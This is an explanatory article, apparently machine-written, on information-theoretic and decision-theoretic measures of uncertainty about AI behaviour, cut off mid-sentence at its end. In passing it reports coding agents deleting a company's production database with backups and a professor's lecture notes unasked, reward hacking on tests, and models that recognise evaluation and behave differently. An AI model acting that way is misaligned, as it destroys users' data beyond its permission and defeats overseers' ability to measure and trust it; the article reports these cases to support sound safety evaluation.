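# Measuring Uncertainty about AI Behaviour: Information-Theoretic and Consequence-Weighted Measures

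## What a developer does not know about a system it is about to release

A developer about to release an AI system has seen how it responds to some test requests. Users will send it far more requests, different from those in the tests, and the developer must decide whether to release it before seeing how it responds to them. Uncertainty about AI behaviour is this gap in the developer's knowledge. Behaviour here means what the system outputs or does in response to a given input.

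Researchers measure this uncertainty in two ways. Measures from information theory, the mathematics of signals and codes, describe how spread out a system's possible behaviours are, or how far they have moved from those of an earlier version. Measures from decision theory and the study of risk describe how much harm the behaviours could do and whether learning more would change the developer's decision. The two kinds of measure can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders, so a developer needs to know what the measure will be used for before choosing one.

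### The system's randomness and the developer's ignorance

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same request should always get the same answer.

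Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The texts differed because servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and rounding then makes the sums slightly different, which can change the model's choice between two tokens that are almost equally likely. When the engineers rewrote the relevant code so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts matched, though the model ran more slowly.

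Most products choose their responses partly at random, so each request has a probability distribution over responses. The distribution gives every possible response a probability, and these add up to 1. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a system as a random function of its prompt. For a given prompt and a behaviour such as refusing a harmful request, the paper defines θ (theta) as the probability that a single response shows that behaviour. A developer who knew θ exactly still could not say what the next response would be.

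But the developer does not know θ either. Determining it exactly would take infinitely many runs, and the developer has only n. Kher and colleagues therefore describe the developer's beliefs about θ with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. If the behaviour occurs r times in n runs, the parameters become α + r and β + n − r, and the best estimate of θ is (α + r) / (α + β + n). Suppose the developer starts with α = β = 1, which treats every value of θ as equally plausible, and sees 3 refusals in 10 runs. The estimate is 4/12, or 33%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. After 300 refusals in 1,000 runs, it is 30%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The extra runs have removed most of the developer's uncertainty about θ, but the system is as random as before, so nobody can predict which runs will end in a refusal.

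The technical literature calls uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge epistemic. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since more data cannot improve on a 50% prediction of heads. It is not always clear whose knowledge is lacking. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), epistemic uncertainty refers to the model's lack of knowledge, and a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question spreads its probability over several answers. To the developer, that spread is part of the system's randomness, and the developer may know its size very well. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) finds that researchers have used each word for several different quantities, and proposes starting from a decision and its loss instead.

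Even if a developer knew θ for each test prompt, it would also need to know which prompts the system will receive. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, points out that users often find prompts that no evaluator tried. The difference in scale between testing and deployment makes this worse. According to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. When they sampled the same query repeatedly, many queries that nearly always got a safe answer produced the unwanted one with some small probability, often below 1%. A test that runs each query once will usually miss these unwanted answers, though they will usually appear in a large deployment. Their remedy is to extrapolate from the riskiest queries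 in the test set to the riskier ones that a larger sample would contain. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of misuse cases. Such forecasts can help a developer spot a danger in advance, but an error of up to a factor of ten in either direction could change a close decision.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why ordinary tests reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in use. The tests cover too few situations, they favour prompts chosen to cause trouble, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and act differently. The OpenAI team instead took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the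 share of bad replies to forecast the share after release.

These forecasts mostly came within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later measured. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", a kind of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how training scores a model's work). The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, and the team estimates that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. On average, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had changed a good deal. OpenAI could draw on about 1.3 million conversations from its own production logs. A developer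 launching its first product has no comparable data and would probably forecast less accurately.

### Wording, meaning, action and consequence

All of this assumes that the developer has decided what counts as the same behaviour, which it could do on at least four levels. The Feynman experiment produced 80 behaviours when counted by exact wording, but fewer when counted by meaning. Queens is part of New York City, so where the texts first diverged, they differed in precision but not in truth. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* notes more generally that a model can have learned the answer to a question and still phrase it in several equally correct ways.

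The level of action matters most for agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to run commands, edit files or spend money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent several times on the same task and measures separately whether it gets the same result and whether it takes the same steps. Two runs can both succeed through different steps, and the difference may matter a great deal to an auditor even if it doesn't matter to the customer. The score for consistent results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the score measures how predictable the results are rather than how good they are.

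The level of consequence covers what happens to people as a result of the system's behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues measure the severity of an agent's violations separately from their frequency, because otherwise an unintended command to delete data and a harmless sorting error would each count as one violation.

Two accidents from 2026 show why an agent's actions and their consequences need separate descriptions. In April a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports, from the founder's account, that the deletion took a single call to the company's cloud provider. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant loss of data. Tom's Hardware's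 *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the other accident, in which Claude was supposed to update page numbers in some old lecture notes and deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus. Dropbox still had copies, so the professor lost some time. Both agents deleted files that nobody had asked them to delete. The difference in harm came largely from where the backups were, which studying the model alone would not reveal.

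Many wordings can share one meaning, but one action can also have several consequences, so moving from wording towards consequence does not simply merge small differences into larger groups. When the text is a command, a small difference in wording can also make a large difference in action. Tom's Hardware mentions another case in which Claude wiped a developer's profile directory and attributed the mistake to a typo.

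### The decisions a measure might serve

A developer measures uncertainty to choose among a fairly small number of options. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, lists these options for the most advanced models. Under Measure 4.2 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, a company may proceed only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again. The European Commission can also order recalls. Enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

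An ordinary customer-service product falls outside that code, but its developer faces much the same four choices:

- release the system as it stands
- restrict it, for instance by limiting who may use it, filtering what it does or taking away its permission to delete anything
- test further, which costs money and delay and helps the decision only if some possible result would change it
- withdraw it, or never release it at all

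Chan suggests that when a developer predicts its own model's behaviour badly, a regulator could ask for more evaluations, require stricter monitoring, or block deployment until the predictions improve.

The code also calls for companies to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments, and lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one factor to consider. Errors such as OpenAI's 21-fold miss could inform that margin. The code leaves each company to justify how wide its margin should be.

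### Two systems that the measures rank in opposite orders

Two imaginary systems answer customers. System A always gives a harmless answer, in one of 1,024 equally likely wordings. System B gives one fixed, harmless reply with probability 0.999, and with probability 0.001 it deletes the customer's records. A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, given the developer's decision. If the developer releases either system, a harmless answer has a loss of zero and a deletion has a loss of $1,000,000.

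Shannon entropy, the best-known measure of spread, is the average surprise of a distribution's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit and one with probability 1/4 has a surprise of 2 bits. Each of A's wordings has probability 1/1,024, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so each has a surprise of 10 bits and the average is also 10 bits. For B, the fixed reply has a surprise of about 0.0014 bits and the deletion about 9.97 bits, so the entropy is 0.999 × 0.0014 + 0.001 × 9.97, or about 0.011 bits.

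Expected loss is the same kind of average, taken over losses instead of surprises. For A it is zero. For B it is 0.999 × $0 + 0.001 × $1,000,000, or $1,000 per run.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible behaviours | 1,024 harmless wordings, each with probability 1/1,024 | One fixed reply (0.999) or deletion of the customer's records (0.001) |
| Shannon entropy | 10 bits | About 0.011 bits |
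| Expected loss per run | $0 | $1,000 |

Measured by entropy, A is nearly 900 times as uncertain as B, but A's expected loss is zero, while B's would ruin most businesses within a week. Comparing meanings instead of wordings narrows the disagreement between the two measures. If A's wordings all mean the same thing, its entropy over meanings is zero, which is below B's. But entropy depends only on probabilities, so B's would still be 0.011 bits if its rare behaviour were a second polite greeting.

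The example has so far assumed that the developer knows the probabilities. Suppose instead that it has only the results of 1,000 test runs of each system. There is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that B deletes nothing in those runs. In that case, the developer sees A give harmless answers in about 640 different wordings and B give the same harmless answer 1,000 times. From these results, B looks more predictable than A and no more dangerous.

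The method of Kher and colleagues, starting from α = β = 1, would still put B's chance of deletion at 1/1,002, for an expected loss of about $998 per run. That is very close to the truth, but partly by luck. The formula that Williams and colleagues use to smooth their counts, (K + ½) / (N + 1) for K cases in N runs, gives about $500. With no deletions on record, the two figures differ only because the methods start from different assumptions. Each method would also give A the same estimate as B, since A has deleted nothing in 1,000 runs either. To tell the two systems apart, the developer would have to run many more tests or look at something other than the outputs, such as whether each system has permission to delete records.

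## Entropy and divergence as measures of behaviour

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution of behaviours is, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one such distribution differs from another. Both are information-theoretic measures that a developer can compute from probabilities alone, without deciding how bad any behaviour would be. This makes them quick to apply, but they do not distinguish harmless surprises from disastrous ones.

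### Shannon entropy

For a distribution p over behaviours x, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where Σ means a sum over all the behaviours. The minus sign keeps the result from being negative, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one behaviour is certain. With n possible behaviours it can be at most log₂ n, which happens when all n are equally likely. System A, with its 1,024 equally likely wordings, therefore has the highest entropy that 1,024 behaviours allow, 10 bits.

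The deletion accounts for nearly nine-tenths of System B's entropy, but the total is still only 0.011 bits. Rare events add little to entropy because their surprise grows much more slowly than their probability shrinks. For example, making the deletion ten times rarer would add only 3.3 bits to its surprise.

### Token entropy and semantic entropy

A developer with access to a language model's next-token probabilities can calculate the entropy at each step of a response. The average over all the steps is the response's token entropy. Researchers mostly use token entropy to guess whether an answer is right, on the theory that a model's probabilities are more spread out when its answer is more likely to be wrong.

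In some small models, token entropy does not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on five standard sets of questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and question sets, mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits, and as low for wrong answers as for right ones. The models gave very short answers, often a single letter, and assigned each token a probability above 0.999.

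Semantic entropy works with whole answers instead. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* gave a version that needs only the text of the answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as follows. The developer asks the model the same question several times, typically ten. A second model then compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Finally, the developer estimates each group's probability, for instance from its share of the answers, and computes the entropy over the groups.

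Mutual entailment is a fairly strict test. In the Feynman experiment, "Queens, New York" entails "New York City" but is not entailed by it, so the 992 texts and the 8 texts would form two groups. Their semantic entropy for that sentence alone would be 0.067 bits, even though all 1,000 texts were correct on the point.

One of Mudgal's examples shows how far token entropy and semantic entropy can differ. A model with half a billion parameters had to choose the best ending for a passage. It answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but the right answer was B. Over five samples, it answered D, A, B, D and C. These answers form four groups with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.4 × 1.322 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.922 bits, out of a maximum of 2.32 for five samples. Because this was above the threshold of 1.343 bits, the software passed the question to a larger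 model, which answered B.

The two figures are very unlikely to describe the same distribution. If the model gave D a probability above 0.999, the chance of getting three other letters in five draws would be at most about one in 100 million. The model probably produced its answers differently in the two measurements, so the example supports the claim that token entropy can mislead more than it supports any explanation of why. Mudgal's tests were also small, with 20 to 50 questions each. Using semantic entropy to identify uncertain questions and pass them to a larger model gave the best accuracy in 13 of the 35 combinations.

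### Corrections to semantic entropy since 2024

Ten samples are often too few to measure semantic entropy accurately. McCabe and colleagues compared small samples with estimates from 100 answers and found that the usual formula underestimates entropy on average, because ten answers often miss rarer meanings. They adapted a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey missed from how many it found only once. The correction brought the ten-sample estimates closer to the 100-sample ones for all five models on all four sets of questions.

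The correction would not help with System B, though. In 99% of samples of ten runs, B would make no deletion. All ten answers would then fall into one group, so no meaning would appear only once, and the corrected estimate would be zero, like the original.

Newer methods also do better at predicting errors. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods on four models and found that none was best everywhere. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. On open-ended questions, semantic entropy averaged 76.1%, and the best method that compares sampled answers averaged 78.3%. Asking the model to list several candidate answers with a probability for each gave 77.1%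 from a single reply and 82.5% when the researchers combined five replies.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that models trained on human preferences often give the same answer each time they are asked a question. On TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions, all ten sampled answers fell into a single semantic group for 40% of the questions. Semantic entropy is zero on those questions whether the answer is right or wrong, so it cannot help detect errors. Token entropy detected errors on them slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 60%.

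Liu traces the effect to the training by comparing two versions of the model Qwen3-14B. The version without this training gave a single group on 1% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the trained version. The size of the effect varies widely, down to 0.5% for the model Tulu-3. It also depends on the test for sameness, and a looser test raised Liu's 40% to 79%. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training? (2026)* likewise finds that variety of meaning falls during post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text, while variety of wording holds steady or grows. In one line of models the fall came with training on preferences, but in another it came earlier, when the model learned to imitate example answers.

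Mudgal found token entropy useless and semantic entropy informative, while Liu found nearly the reverse on many questions. Mudgal's models were very small, and Liu's had up to 14 billion parameters. A developer would have to check which measure, if either, is informative about its own model.

Even a perfect estimate of semantic entropy would measure only how much the answers disagree. *The Confidence Manifold (2026)* reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of just 58% on TruthfulQA, because models repeat popular misconceptions with confidence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models (2026)* points out that an honest "I don't know" can also have low entropy, which makes it look the same as a confident correct answer.

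Long responses raise a further difficulty, since a model that has made one false claim tends to build on it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. These later claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones.

### KL divergence

The KL divergence of a distribution p from a reference distribution q is

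D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, with no upper limit.

Suppose System B replaces an earlier version that deleted records in 1 run in 10,000. With the new version as p and the old one as q, the deletion is ten times as likely and contributes 0.001 × log₂ 10, or 0.0033 bits. The fixed reply is slightly less likely and contributes 0.999 × log₂(0.999 / 0.9999), or −0.0013 bits. The divergence is the sum, 0.0020 bits, while the expected loss has risen from $100 to $1,000 per run. Suppose System A drops half its wordings and uses the other 512 equally often. Each remaining wording is twice as likely as before, so the divergence is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. This is about 500 times the divergence for B, although A's expected loss is still zero.

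Divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the old version as p and the new one as q, B's divergence is about half as large, at 0.00097 bits, and A's is infinite, because the old version used wordings that the new one never uses. For the same reason, if a new version does something the old one could never do, its divergence from the old one is infinite, whether the new behaviour is a deletion or a greeting.

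When developers train a model on human preferences, they often use KL divergence to penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. Liu found that models trained with this penalty could still lose much of the variety in their answers.

The result also depends on which replies the developer counts as the same behaviour. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a clinical system that can reply "urgent review" or "immediate escalation", which mean the same thing. Under one version of the prompt, these replies have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. Under another, they have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.40. If the other replies keep their probabilities, the divergence between the two distributions over phrases is 0.31 bits. The combined probability of the two replies is 0.60 in both cases, so the divergence between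 the distributions over meanings is zero. Dixon argues that evaluators should fix such groupings in advance and test them on new cases, because the language model doesn't supply them.

Comparing several models can reveal disagreement that their individual entropies don't measure. *CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the average semantic entropy of a set of models to their average KL divergence from the pooled distribution. If two models each give the same answer every time, but their answers differ, both have zero entropy and each diverges from the pool by 1 bit. With three models on 200 trivia questions, the combined score had an AUROC of 77%, compared with 69% for semantic entropy alone. The combined score is still zero when all the models make the same mistake every time.

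Chakrabarti uses a stronger model as the reference. The divergence then equals the cross-entropy (the average surprise of the first model's output under the stronger model's probabilities) minus the first model's entropy. The first model's probabilities give only the entropy, so a method that relies on them alone cannot calculate the divergence.

KL divergence is also only the average of the logarithm of p(x)/q(x), which can vary a great deal around the same mean. When Chakrabarti reduced this variation and held the mean fixed, unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Two systems with the same divergence from a reference can therefore differ greatly in how often they produce falsehoods.

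*Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (Nguyen and Zhu, 2026) proposes scoring a model's safety by the largest KL divergence that a hard-to-detect attack could cause in its outputs. The score does not depend on whether the new outputs are harmful.

### Reasons to use them

The developer of a general assistant can't list everything that users will do with it, let alone say how bad each outcome would be. The developer can still compute entropy and KL divergence, because neither requires this information. A large divergence between two versions of the assistant can reveal a change that nobody thought to test for, and people can then read the responses and judge whether the change matters.

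Entropy and KL divergence also add up across independent parts. If System A answers two unrelated requests, the entropy of the pair is 20 bits. In a single response, each token depends on the ones before it, but the entropy of the whole is still the sum of the average entropies at each step, and KL divergence works the same way. A developer can use this to find where in a long response two versions start to differ. Expected loss also adds up if the losses do, but the harm done by a single token is much harder to determine.

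Token entropy takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. But Wang and Zhang note that these probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. Semantic entropy can be estimated without them, but this requires generating extra answers. Mudgal's procedure typically used about 640 tokens per question, including those used by the larger model, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer.

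### Swapping the labels

The central objection to entropy is that it stays the same when the outcomes swap probabilities. Suppose System B instead deletes the customer's records with probability 0.999 and replies politely with probability 0.001. The entropy is still 0.011 bits, because the formula uses only the probabilities, but the expected loss rises from $1,000 to $999,000 per run.

| Chance of deletion per run | Shannon entropy | Expected loss per run |
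|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | $0 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 bits | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | $500,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 bits | $999,000 |
| 1 | 0 bits | $1,000,000 |

A system that deletes the records every time has zero entropy, the same as one that never deletes them. Similarly, in Mudgal's study, the model Gemma3-1B had near-zero semantic entropy on every set of questions because it gave the same answer each time, often a wrong one, so the software never flagged its mistakes.

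Whether a high score is good depends on the use. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse (2026)* uses semantic entropy to measure how varied a model's stories are, so a high score is good. Someone checking factual answers would treat the same score as a warning.

Entropy measures uncertainty, not harm. It is the lowest expected loss in one particular forecasting task, but the losses in that task are unrelated to harms such as deleted records. Any link between entropy and harm therefore has to come from evidence about the system in question. Semantic entropy predicts factual errors fairly well when a model's right answers agree and its wrong ones vary, but poorly when the model keeps repeating one wrong answer. A harmful action could follow either pattern.

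KL divergence does somewhat better, because comparison with a trusted reference can reveal a consistent fault. A version that always deletes records has a divergence from System B of log₂(1/0.001), or 9.97 bits, which would alarm a developer who had found B acceptable. But if B's rare behaviour had been a second greeting, a version that always used that greeting would also score 9.97 bits. And if two versions share a fault, the divergence between them can be zero. Some inequalities bound the harm when divergence is small, but only with further assumptions about the losses.

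### The "Hot Mess" study

A developer may also want to know whether a system's failures are the same each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study this because a consistent failure could mean that a system is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, whereas erratic failures look more like industrial accidents. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

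Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. For multiple-choice questions, bias² is the KL divergence between the right answer and the average, and variance is the mean KL divergence between the average and the individual answers. The study defines incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the errors are the same every time, to 1, when they are all inconsistent.

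The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025 and now well behind the best models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, mostly with at least 30 samples per question. The team recorded which automated tests each attempted software repair passed. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

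The clearest finding was that incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This was not only because models reason longer on hard questions. When the team split the samples for each question at their median length, the longer half was still more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

As Qwen3 models grew, their incoherence fell on easy questions but held steady or rose on the hardest ones, though these latter results were noisy. In the optimiser experiment, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably behave erratically rather than consistently pursue a wrong goal.

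Critics objected that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large the error is. The deletion example shows this if error is squared distance, which the team also tried. Each run scores 1 for a deletion and 0 otherwise, with 0 as the target. If the chance of deletion is p, the error is p, bias² is p² and the variance is p − p², so the incoherence is 1 − p. System B, which deletes records once in 1,000 runs, has an incoherence of 99.9%, while a system that deletes them every time has an incoherence of zero. Critics also disliked the word "incoherence", because a highly capable system whose few remaining errors were random would count as almost entirely incoherent.

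In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues answer that the measure is meant to describe what kind of errors a system makes, not how often it makes them. The revised paper calls it "error-incoherence". They also accept that the measure requires a known right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it means accepting that a developer can't judge from the share alone whether a system is safe enough to release.

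The split can still help a developer choose a remedy. Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias, and in the study's test with o4-mini, averaging twice as many answers halved the variance. Suppose System B had to propose each action three times and could act only on the majority. If the proposals were independent, the chance of a deletion would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million, and the expected loss would fall from $1,000 to about $3 per run. The same vote wouldn't prevent the deletion if a system proposed it every time. The vote has to come before the action because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent in the real world usually can't go back and try again.

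## Uncertainty measured by the loss it causes in a decision

If a developer can list its options and the possible losses from each, it can measure its uncertainty in terms of those losses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (DeGroot, 1962) considers an experimenter who wants to quantify their uncertainty about the true state of the world. It suggests choosing the measure according to how the experimenter will use the knowledge. If the experimenter knows the available actions and their losses, the losses should determine the measure.

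The measure that results is the minimum expected loss, meaning the expected loss of the best decision available on present beliefs. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, define it in essence as

H(P) = min over a of E_P[L(z, a)]

Here z is the fact unknown to the developer, a is a decision, L(z, a) is the loss from decision a when the fact is z, and E_P is the average under the developer's beliefs P. H(P) is the smallest expected loss among the decisions available to the developer. Grünwald and Dawid call it generalised entropy because it equals Shannon entropy for one particular loss function.

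*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* points out that two people with the same beliefs may therefore need different measures of uncertainty. For example, a release manager and an engineer who compresses the system's logs could agree on every probability and both be right while disagreeing about how uncertain the system's behaviour is.

### Variance and entropy as special cases

Suppose the developer must forecast a number z, such as next week's complaints, and its loss is the square of the error. If m is the mean of z under the developer's beliefs, the expected loss of forecasting a is

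E[(z − a)²] = Var(z) + (a − m)²

The second term is zero when a = m and positive otherwise, so the best forecast is the mean. The loss that remains is the variance. If the developer thinks 10 and 30 complaints are equally likely, it should forecast 20. The forecast will be wrong by 10 either way, so the loss will be 10² = 100, which is the variance.

Now suppose the developer must announce a whole probability distribution q over the possible outcomes. When z happens, its loss is log₂(1/q(z)), so it pays heavily for having called the outcome improbable. This is the log loss, and its expected value is

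E_P[log₂(1/q(z))] = Shannon entropy of P + D(P‖q)

The divergence is zero only when q = P, so the best announcement is the developer's true beliefs. The remaining loss is the Shannon entropy of those beliefs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* credits both results to Philip Dawid's 1998 work.

Grünwald and Dawid also explain the log loss as the length of a code. A good code gives short codewords to common outcomes and long ones to rare outcomes, and an outcome with probability q(z) ideally gets log₂(1/q(z)) binary digits. Recording which of System A's 1,024 wordings each customer received takes 10 digits per reply. Entropy is the right measure for anyone who must forecast or encode every detail, because uncertainty about any detail adds to their expected loss.

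Other loss functions give other measures of uncertainty. Suppose the developer must guess which outcome will occur and loses 1 if it is wrong. Its best guess is the most probable outcome, so its minimum expected loss is 1 minus that outcome's probability. This is 0.999 for System A, because any guess at the next wording is almost certain to be wrong, and 0.001 for System B.

### Whether entropy avoids choosing a loss

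DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* argues that using entropy involves choosing a loss, although entropy appears independent of that choice. A measure of uncertainty is concave if blending two sets of beliefs never gives less uncertainty than the average of the two. Any suitably regular concave measure is the minimum expected loss of some decision problem, so choosing the measure amounts to choosing a loss. A developer that uses entropy has in effect chosen the log loss, which is the same for an unforeseen greeting as for an unforeseen deletion of the same probability.

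The best defence of entropy comes from Lindley, who in 1956 built on Shannon's work to propose a measure of the information in an experiment. Lindley meant it for experiments that aim at knowledge of the world rather than at a decision. Such knowledge can serve many decisions that nobody has thought of yet, and a measure tied to one decision leaves out its value for those others.

That defence suits a research team studying a new model better than it suits a developer with a release date. The developer has only a few options, and even a rough loss for each will usually reflect the developer's concerns better than the log loss does. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* concedes that the right loss can be hard to determine in practice. But a rough figure is often enough, because many different losses lead to the same decision.

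### Subtracting the loss that knowledge would not remove

The minimum expected loss is a flawed measure of uncertainty because it also counts harm that is certain. Suppose a fault in a deployed system is certain to delete a customer's records, and the developer cannot prevent it. Every option has a loss of $1,000,000, so the minimum expected loss is $1,000,000, even though the developer already knows what will happen.

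Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, correct this by subtracting the average loss that would remain if the decision-maker always knew z before deciding:

U(P) = min over a of E_P[L(z, a)] − E_P[min over a of L(z, a)]

In the example, both terms are $1,000,000, so the uncertainty is zero. Decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information, because it is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn z. For squared error and log loss, the subtracted term is zero because a forecaster who knows the outcome incurs no loss.

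The subtraction also gives different results for System B and its mirror image, which has the same entropy but deletes a customer's records 999 times in 1,000. Suppose the developer can block any reply before it takes effect, at a cost of $2 in lost business. Without further knowledge, the best policy for either system is to block every reply, so the minimum expected loss is $2 per run. With perfect knowledge, the developer would block only the deletions. This would save nearly $2 per run for System B, where deletions are rare, but only a fifth of a cent for the mirror image, where the developer would still have to block 999 replies in 1,000.

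### A release decision

A developer has to decide whether to release a system that may have a serious flaw. Releasing it gains $100,000 if the system is sound and loses $1.9 million if it is flawed. Holding it back gains and loses nothing. The developer puts the chance of a flaw at 4%.

| | System sound (96%) | System flawed (4%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1,900 | 20 |
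| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release only if sound, which takes perfect knowledge | 100 | 0 | 96 |

Given its current beliefs, the developer should release the system, for an expected gain of 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 1,900 = 20. If it could find out for certain whether the system was flawed, it would release only a sound one, for an expected gain of 0.96 × 100 = 96. Perfect information is therefore worth 96 − 20 = 76, and no test for this flaw can be worth more. Written as losses, the two terms of Gottwald and Braun's formula are −20 and −96. The first is negative, so it can hardly measure uncertainty by itself, but the difference between the two is still 76.

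The developer's uncertainty about whether the system is flawed has an entropy of only 0.24 bits. Suppose the developer also thinks the system is equally likely to write "colour" or "color". This uncertainty has an entropy of 1 bit, about four times as much. But the developer would make the same decision and gain the same amount under either spelling, so learning the spelling is worth nothing.

Releasing is better than holding back whenever the chance of a flaw is below 5%, because at 5% the expected gain (0.95 × 100) equals the expected loss (0.05 × 1,900). This threshold depends only on the ratio of 1,900 to 100, so the developer doesn't need precise figures for either amount if it has a fair idea of how many successful releases one bad release would cancel out.

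A mistaken belief causes the developer a loss only if it leads to the wrong decision. If the right probability was 10%, releasing had an expected loss of 100, which the developer would have avoided by holding back. If the right probability was 1%, the developer was also mistaken but still made the correct decision, so the mistake caused no loss. Grünwald and Dawid call this extra loss a discrepancy and show that under log loss it is the KL divergence.

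The 4% and the 1,900 are estimates, and getting them is often the hardest part. The rule uses averages, so a developer that most fears one ruinous outcome may prefer a criterion based on the worst cases.

### The value of an imperfect test

Real tests miss some flaws and raise some false alarms. The value of such a test is the difference between the minimum expected loss without it and the average minimum expected loss after its result:

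value of the test = H(z) − H(z | result)

*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (Xu, 2020) calls the second term generalised conditional entropy. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gives the classic treatment of the calculation and names the result the expected value of sample information.

Suppose a test catches 75% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound systems. The developer can work out its value in four steps:

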